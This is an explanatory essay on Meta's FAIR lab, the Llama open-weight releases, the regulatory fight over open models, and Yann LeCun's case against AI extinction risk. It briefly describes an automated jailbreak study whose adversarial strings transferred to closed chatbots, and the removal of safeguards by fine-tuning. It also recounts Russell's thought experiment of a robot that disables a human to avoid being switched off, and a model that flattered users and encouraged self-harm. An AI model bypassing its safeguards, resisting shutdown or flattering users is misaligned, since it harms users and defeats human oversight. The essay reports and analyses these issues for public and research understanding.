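# Meta's FAIR lab and AI safety: its influence on the debate and how its record is judged

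## FAIR and the release of Llama

FAIR is Meta's artificial intelligence research laboratory. Meta, then called Facebook, founded it in December 2013 as Facebook AI Research, and the initials now stand for Fundamental AI Research. The lab matters to AI safety because it built the first of the Llama models, whose release changed how companies distribute AI and what researchers and governments argue about. It also matters because its founding director, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, became the best-known scientist to reject warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

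LeCun announced the lab in a Facebook post on 9 December 2013. Drobnis (2013) reprinted the post two days later in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*. LeCun would run the lab while keeping a part-time professorship at New York University. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), his first question to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had been whether Facebook would release its research openly. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, because the company already released its platform software openly. LeCun directed FAIR until 2018 and was then the company's chief AI scientist until 2025, when he left to start his own firm.

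FAIR kept to the policy. The Next Web (2020) reported that the lab published almost all of its papers and released most of its code, data sets and tools. It added that the motive was not pure altruism, since openness gave Facebook some influence over research outside the company. The main example is PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks. A handful of FAIR researchers built it on top of an older open-source library, and Facebook announced it at the start of 2017. Meta later said that researchers liked its simple interface and the way it fitted into Python, the programming language most of them already used. By 2018, PyTorch had a developers' conference with speakers from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tesla. FAIR's rivals were using its tools years before Llama existed. Releasing PyTorch, a tool for making models, caused little alarm, but releasing a capable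 finished model later caused more.

### Open weights, open source and transparency

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use it to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Its behavior is determined by its weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers produced by training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If it lets anyone download them, the model has open weights. The company then has no practical way to take the model back, and anyone with the weights can run it without permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, and this can add abilities or weaken safeguards.

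Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. It means a system that anyone may use, study, modify and share, with enough information about the data and code to do so in practice. From Llama 2 onwards, almost anybody could download the weights and use them for free, in a business as well as a university. But Meta did not release the training data, and the licence forbade certain uses. It also restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a clause that Goldman reads as a barrier to Meta's largest competitors. Llama therefore has open weights but is not open source, although Meta has always called it that.

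In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of "polluting" the term "open source", which the organization had coined. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the strict definition. He may well have been right, but that is a reason to use a different term for Llama. Google and Microsoft had already switched to "open weights" for their own models.

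Transparency is separate from releasing weights. It concerns what a company discloses about its data, its testing, the risks it found and how people use its models. A company could keep a model closed and still publish a long account of how its staff tested it. Downloadable weights let outsiders examine a model, but they don't reveal what it was trained on.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

In November 2022, before Llama, FAIR released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with an online demo and freely available weights. Users found that it cited nonexistent papers and would write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers took the demo down after three days, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

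FAIR was more cautious with its next release, LLaMA, a set of four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, announced on 24 February 2023. The researchers had trained fairly small models on a lot of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because they reckoned that running a model costs more over its life than training it. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most standard tests. FAIR published the code for running the models and listed its data sources, all of them publicly available, but it restricted access to the weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for them, Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. When asked on X why Meta had restricted access, LeCun recalled that the last time it had opened a language model to everyone, people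 "threw vitriol at our face".

The restriction lasted a week, until a link to the full weights appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March and copies spread. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, and later to GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. Both complied, but this did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. One security researcher predicted a lot of personalised spam and phishing, and in June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the release.

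Other people started building on LLaMA at once. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest model into Alpaca, which followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's models, at modest cost. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran the models on an ordinary laptop. Together AI used FAIR's list of sources to start rebuilding the training data for anyone to use. Some of this work didn't depend on the leak, because Meta had meant to approve academics like those at Stanford, and the list of sources was in the published paper. But after the leak, Meta could no longer choose who took part.

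LeCun told Goldman that the demand took Meta's leaders by surprise. Companies wanted a model they could run themselves and adapt to their needs, such as legal work at a law firm or patient data at a health-care company. The leadership began holding weekly calls about whether to open the next version. Sceptics asked how Meta would charge for something customers were used to getting for free, and what legal liability it would face if someone used the model for a hacking spree. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who by then ran FAIR, argued that outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply, which mattered because Meta was badly behind. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on a talk LeCun gave in 2026, says he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, pressed for release until Zuckerberg agreed: "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

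Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, with downloadable weights and a licence that allowed most commercial uses. It did not name the data sets used to train the model. With the first LLaMA, released about five months earlier, Meta had restricted access to the weights but given a fairly full account of its data sources.

### FAIR, Meta and LeCun

Soon after the first Llama release, Zuckerberg assembled a team from across the company, including FAIR, to get generative AI into Meta's products quickly. He put Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, in charge. This product group, GenAI, took over Llama. Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta's Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025) summarises a November 2025 post in which LeCun said that a small FAIR team in Paris built the first Llama, that GenAI produced Llama 2, 3 and 4, and that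 he worked on none of them. He said his role was to push for an open Llama 2.

LeCun had a motive to say so, because Llama 4 had disappointed. The Decoder quotes him admitting that its published test results "were fudged a little bit". But earlier accounts agree with him. In 2024, when Llama was a success and he could have claimed credit for it, he told Goldman that Zuckerberg had made the final decision on Llama 2. In Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Pineau counted the first Llama among FAIR's releases and described the launch of Llama 2 as an effort by all of Meta.

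FAIR was responsible for a culture of publication, for PyTorch, and for the first LLaMA, which it tried to keep among researchers. Meta's management chose to release Llama 2 and its successors under a commercial licence. LeCun argued for that inside the company, but his public statements about the dangers of AI were his own views and did not bind the lab or the company. His position and Meta's sometimes differed. For almost three years he promoted a plan for many countries to train one open model together without handing over their data. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said he had tried to win over Meta's leadership, "but that didn't quite fly".

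### Did FAIR make open weights normal?

Meta's Llama models followed several earlier open releases. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that OpenAI released its first GPT model openly in 2018 and its second in stages, before closing later ones. In 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI published GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, under a licence more permissive than any Llama has had. BigScience, a large international research collaboration, released the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM in July 2022. Two months before BLOOM, Meta had released its OPT models on terms close to LLaMA's. It offered the smaller versions for download and the largest to researchers who applied, and it barred commercial use. A state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi opened its Falcon models to business use at the end of May 2023, before Meta released Llama 2 with a commercial licence.

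Earlier open models did not perform well at a usable size. BLOOM and the largest OPT needed racks of expensive processors and were weak for models that large, while GPT-J was small but clearly weaker than GPT-3. LLaMA performed well on hardware a small laboratory could afford, which made it worth copying. Björkegren writes that after LLaMA, variants flooded the market and other developers released open weights too: Mistral in France, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and eventually Google and OpenAI.

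Llama didn't necessarily cause what came after it, but in some cases the link is direct. Two of Mistral's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-wrote the LLaMA paper. They left Meta in 2023 and had released an open-weight model by September. According to Fortune (2025), more than half of the paper's authors left within months of its publication. Llama's influence on Chinese models is less well known. Alibaba's engineers wrote in their first technical report on the company's Qwen models that they had adopted LLaMA's approach, and DeepSeek's first language model largely followed LLaMA's design.

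For a time, Llama also dominated the use of open models. Goldman reported more than 600 million downloads by November 2024, though downloads are a loose measure because one user or automated system can fetch the same file many times. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told her that over 90% of the open models then in use were based on Llama. His figure was an estimate, but he had no obvious reason to flatter Meta and later documented its decline.

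*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says that 2025 "saw the end of Llama". Alibaba's Qwen took its place. Rai (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had been downloaded over 3 billion times in six months. Derivatives, the models that other people build from a released one, are probably a better sign of influence than downloads, because they take work to make. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, which is 4.7 times the count for Llama and 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models.

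Researchers have also moved toward Qwen. Among papers that used a single family of models, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22.0%, Llama in 8.6% and Mistral in less than 1%. Results for individual models are mixed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compared similarly sized Llama and Qwen models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen had 207 follow-up models to Llama's 55, but at 7 to 8 billion, Llama led by 287 to 33.

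FAIR contributed a model good enough to change people's minds about what open weights were for, and a published recipe that its eventual Chinese competitors started from. It did not invent the release of weights, nor did it choose to make LLaMA available to everyone. A leaker first made the model widely available, and Zuckerberg then made open release company policy.

### The Muse models and Meta's change of mind

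By then Meta was having its own doubts about open source. In 2024 Zuckerberg had called it "necessary for a positive AI future", but in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted, he was writing about the risks of superintelligence and the need for care over what to release. In June 2025 he had created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to build the company's next models. Its first, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. It ran in Meta's own apps, and a few selected partners could use it through an API. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said only that it hoped to open-source later versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. When an interviewer told LeCun that people no longer saw Meta as the company carrying the torch, he answered "Carrying the PyTorch", referring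 to the open-source machine-learning library developed at Meta.

The break ended after four months, on 10 August, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a PC with a single graphics card. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day against leaving AI in a few hands. He said in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were raising. On 15 October Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing. Because the licence is not free for every developer, the model is again open weights rather than open source. Programs that can run it include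 llama.cpp, which Gerganov wrote for the first LLaMA.

Competition contributed to Meta's return to open-source models, and principle may have too. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support. Meta was also behind when LeCun and Pineau made their case in 2023. If this pattern holds, Meta is least likely to stay open when it is ahead.

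The release of open-weight models no longer depends on Meta. The company released no new flagship language model with open weights in the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. This seems to have had little effect on developers, who added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day in the first seven months of 2026. By August, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Chinese developers led in open weights, with models that rivalled the top American systems. Meta matters more within the United States, where Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models but Meta's are now the largest. Zuckerberg still decides whether Meta will release more of them.

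## The argument over open weights and the rules proposed for them

Meta and LeCun made a case for open weights that has four premises:

1. Outsiders can study an open model and repair its faults.
2. Released weights add little to what criminals and hostile states can already do.
3. Control of AI by a few companies is a greater danger than misuse.
4. The law should bind harmful uses of AI, because duties on developers would put an end to open release.

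The premises are independent, so someone can accept, for example, that outside study is useful and still want the most capable models to stay closed.

### Can outsiders make a model safer?

Outside study is a strong argument for open weights. Researchers who have a model's weights can watch and change the calculations inside it, while those who use a closed model through its maker's website see only its answers. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the internal activity of Llama models separated true statements from false ones along a simple direction. When they altered that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Work like this might one day lead to a way to detect when an AI is lying.

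Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, experimented on Vicuna, a chatbot that academics had fine-tuned from LLaMA. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made it answer requests it should have refused. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, so an open model helped to expose a weakness in closed ones. By 2025 researchers had alternatives to Llama, such as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that nearly matched the best closed ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to independent safety studies of R1.

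Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers who want to know how a bias got into a model need its training data as well as its weights. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers can use an open model to look for flaws in closed ones.

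In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that open-source software has proved more secure because more people find its faults and everyone can easily upgrade. The point about upgrades is weaker than the point about finding faults, because users can remove a released model's safeguards and its developer cannot recall it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

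### What a release adds to existing dangers

The claim that released weights add little is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines or other tools. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure. Joelle Pineau, then the head of FAIR, was one of their paper's 25 authors.

A reported military use of Llama is a good case to try it on. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The steps run as follows:

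1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Here the users worked for a well-funded state. They fine-tuned Llama to process intelligence and answer questions about military operations.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Armies already sift intelligence with software, and China's was investing in AI long before Llama.
3. List the existing defences. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no means of enforcing it against the Chinese army. American export controls on advanced chips were a more serious obstacle, though a model this small needs few chips.
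4. Look for evidence that the open model added something. The researchers found that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured performance or say whether the army was using it. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, which Pineau called a drop in the ocean. Alibaba had already released an open model of similar size.
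5. Ask how easily others could defend against whatever the model adds. Nobody could take Llama away from China, but the United States could use it as well. Within days of the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Outsiders know only what the researchers chose to publish, and the comparison assumes that they could have built much the same tool on Alibaba's model.

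On this evidence, Llama gave the Chinese army very little. Meta took the same view, calling the role of a single, outdated model irrelevant next to China's own spending on AI. But this conclusion depends on the model being old and ordinary, and would not apply to a release well ahead of anything China had. The comparison with Alibaba also slightly understates Llama's contribution, since Alibaba's engineers had borrowed LLaMA's design.

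Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of the studies, so for most dangers those studies could not show whether open models made things worse. In their own analysis, they found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune open image models to make them and run the models on a laptop.

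The finding on software flaws, from February 2024, rests on the assumption that defenders will keep better tools than attackers, and later evidence has weakened it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that DeepSeek R1 scored over 90% on a test of offensive hacking knowledge, although the test was multiple-choice. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that AI is being used in real cyberattacks.

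Their more basic objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new release raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% from its previous level. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after twenty releases the risk is more than two and a half times what it was. Measuring from a fixed date would reveal the increase, but no single developer would be responsible for most of it. Defenders of open weights can reply that benefits and defences accumulate too. That may be right, but then someone has to compare the totals, which can't be done by analysing one release at a time.

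### Concentrated power

LeCun thought the alternative to open release was worse. In a 2023 post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation. If campaigners against AI risk got their way, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI". His later arguments were more about culture and politics. He expects nearly all contact with digital information to go through AI systems. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in his 2026 speech at the United Nations, he called it "very dangerous" for democracy and linguistic diversity if a few American and Chinese companies owned those systems.

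Zuckerberg's version is about the balance of power. He wrote in Meta's essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He also argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, while a world in which everyone had one would find and fix its weaknesses.

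The lawyer example works because the two sides in a court case have similar tasks. An attack with a disease is different because the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect everybody. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and can get more out of the same models. That is plausible for software, but computing power alone cannot manufacture and distribute a vaccine. He is more cautious about biological risk, and proposes controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. He also says companies should change their strategy if harmful examples emerge, but a change would not affect copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

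It is also unclear how much open weights do to spread power. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to help companies that build products on top of models, but not to loosen the hold of the few firms that supply chips and computing. They put the computing cost of training Llama 2 at around $6 million. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most countries and companies can adapt an open model only if somebody richer decides to release one. Responding to Zuckerberg's essay, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, rejected the choice between concentrated and widespread superintelligence. He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause (Fortune, 2026).

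### Rules for uses or duties for developers

LeCun wanted governments to regulate the applications of AI and leave research and development alone. A bank or hospital knows what it is using a model for, and a regulator can inspect it. The developer of an open model usually doesn't know who its users are, and cannot monitor them, block them or withdraw the model. If the law makes the developer responsible for preventing harm, the safe course is not to release an open model. De Gregorio, who takes the danger of misuse seriously, agrees that broad duties of care favour closed models for this reason. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun co-authored, argues that safety depends on where and how people use a model. A model that writes a persuasive email, for instance, lacks the information to distinguish a customer from the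 target of a fraud.

Rules on use, though, deter only people who fear the law. They do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or someone planning a mass killing, and the developer is the last one who can check a model before such people have it. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, including what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it for harm.

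A duty of that kind would not necessarily end open release. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in this way and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to the same review, this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added later. LeCun's argument is good against a duty to control what users do, but much weaker against a duty to test first. However, testing protects people only if a bad result can stop the release, and the two sides disagree about whether a government should have the power to stop one.

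### From the senators' letter to the California veto

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023 about the LLaMA leak. In the letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023), they conceded much of Meta's case, accepting that open models help researchers find faults and keep a few corporations from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta had released LLaMA with minimal protections and no meaningful assessment of the risks. They wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA produced it. They asked what Meta had done to prevent a leak and whether it had considered offering access through its own servers instead.

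VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed his commitment to open science at a company meeting. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to almost everyone. It came with safety training, a guide to responsible use and a list of forbidden uses, which partly answered the senators' concerns. The senators had no visible effect on the decision to release the model, and Congress passed no law in response.

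LeCun argued for open models before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* quotes him in favour of the free exchange of "open source code, and trained models". But he also asked governments to agree on common standards, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023). Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had already told a House committee that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American values and interests, as VentureBeat reported. LeCun probably gave the argument more weight, because he was a famous scientist from a company that had just released a leading open model. The following month, President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to study open weights and did not restrict them, but there is no good evidence that the hearing was the reason.

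In June 2023, LeCun was among more than 150 executives and researchers who signed an open letter against the draft EU AI Act. The final law exempts providers of open-source models from some requirements, mainly technical documentation, but they must still publish a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took almost four times as many.

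De Gregorio complained that the law left "open source" ambiguous. Llama would not qualify under a strict reading, while a loose one could let risky models escape scrutiny. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences limit the number of users, as Llama's does, so Meta gained little from it. Meta's part in winning the exemption was probably also small, because Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI had campaigned for one and the French government had pressed for lighter rules on behalf of Mistral.

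The Commerce Department's study was more important for the American debate. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the resulting report in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect and evaluate evidence and act if the risks grew. The agency framed the question in terms of marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had in a paper that February. Meta made a submission, but so did Hugging Face, Mozilla and many others. FAIR's clearest link to the report is that Pineau co-wrote the February paper, though most of her co-authors worked at universities and nonprofits.

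California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went further than anything in Washington. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. No Llama model then available was large enough to be covered, but future ones might have been.

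Meta told Wiener that the bill would discourage open release because developers would be liable for things they could not control. LeCun said on X that it would stop the distribution of open-source AI platforms. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought the bill was light regulation and pointed out that the large companies had already promised to test for such dangers. Meta had made that promise in Seoul in May. Wiener amended the bill to address the objections, so that the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model could become responsible for the result.

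This answered many of Meta's and LeCun's objections, but not all. Stripping a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million, and a developer would still have had to take reasonable care to guard against it. If a model could help to kill thousands of people, reasonable care might have meant keeping it closed. Supporters saw that as the purpose of the bill. LeCun did not expect language models to become that dangerous, so he saw the requirement as a large burden with no benefit.

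Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. This second objection is close to LeCun's view that governments should regulate applications. But a law that met the first objection by covering smaller models would reach more open developers.

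Meta was one of many opponents of the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter from founders. Google and OpenAI opposed it although they kept their best models closed, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had invested in, warned that universities and small companies would lose access to open models. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. The bill would quite likely have failed even without Meta's lobbying. Llama may have mattered more than the lobbying, because it gave start-ups and academics something specific to lose. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

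### Washington since 2025

By then the federal government was promoting open weights. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for leading American open models, mainly to compete for influence abroad, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. Llama had helped make open models respectable in Washington, and the release of DeepSeek R1 that January made promoting them urgent. Meanwhile, Zuckerberg was becoming more hesitant about releasing Meta's models openly.

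In June 2026 LeCun, who no longer worked for Meta, attacked American limits on foreigners' use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that he compared the limits to a ban on the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." Both models are closed, so Anthropic could obey the limits, which the developer of a downloadable model could not do. In making the comparison, LeCun also assumes that these models mainly spread knowledge and do not carry out attacks, which his critics dispute.

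Zuckerberg's August essay asked the government not to restrict foreign open models and to relax the limits on training data that he said held American developers back. He also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), the administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models. Zuckerberg proposed that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers could protect critical systems before release. This would give officials warning of a dangerous model but not the power to stop its release. He said that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead.

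So far the government has mostly taken the approach he wanted toward open models. Five days before the essay appeared, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration would leave such models out of its voluntary reviews. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered. Washington had not banned Chinese open models either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (The Star, 2026).

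Meta is now one of many companies and groups opposing broad restrictions on open models. In July it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 20 technology companies in asking policymakers to avoid such restrictions, according to Miller (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December, based partly on lower costs.

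Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Meta and LeCun had fought a duty of care in California, and the power to block a model goes further. The government could block a closed model after release, once a danger had appeared, but it would have to decide whether to block an open one before release.

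## LeCun's case against extinction risk and the replies to it

LeCun objects to such powers partly because he does not expect any model to threaten humanity. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In October 2026 he told Fortune that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

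LeCun argues that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI because they have no model of the physical world and cannot plan. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build future systems to pursue objectives that people set, within limits the systems cannot override. He says those systems will become safe the way jet engines did, through repeated building, testing and repair.

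Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, that could only delay the danger. He expects machines to eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, and his own research is meant to help them do so. His case against extinction risk therefore depends on his other three claims being true of the machines he hopes to build.

### How far language models can go

A world model is a system's internal representation of how the world behaves, which it can use to plan and predict the results of its actions. LeCun thinks LLMs lack a good one because they learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child picks up by watching and touching things. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs of the time were trained on.

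He also presented a mathematical argument in talks from 2023. An LLM writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, these errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one, then an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time.

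The formula is correct, but it rests on false assumptions. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning and find and fix some of their own mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a single uncorrected error would have made it fail the check. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December.

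At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, according to a Korean news report (Park 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He added that AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system to handle tasks they weren't trained for.

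That exception is a big one, because hackers attack software and AI researchers spend much of their time writing it. A system that was good at nothing else could still break into computers and help to build its successor. The mathematics also seems to be a form of planning, since a long proof requires a system to choose intermediate goals and work towards them. LeCun's argument is stronger for robots, because a proof checker catches a system's mistakes immediately and a robot working in a kitchen has no equivalent.

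Many researchers shared his doubts until recently. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. They answered before the results of 2026, so their views may have changed.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that being clever does not by itself make an animal want to dominate others, just as having horns does not. They cited orangutans, which are intelligent but live mostly alone, and female elephants, which cooperate without a clear hierarchy. They thought people confuse intelligence with the drive for domination because humans evolved as violent primates, among whom clever individuals could gain status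 and have more offspring. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through that process. They worried about AI weapons and lost jobs, but expected robots to remain under human command even in the worst case.

In a Facebook discussion of the essay, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, but it has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best policy is therefore to press the button, however small *p* is, even if the robot has no hatred, ambition or survival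 instinct.

Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same useful subgoals, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding interference. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point.

LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, and people could then switch it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add more. If all this failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell replied that he had only pointed out the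 best policy for the robot he had defined, and that this policy followed without any drive for power.

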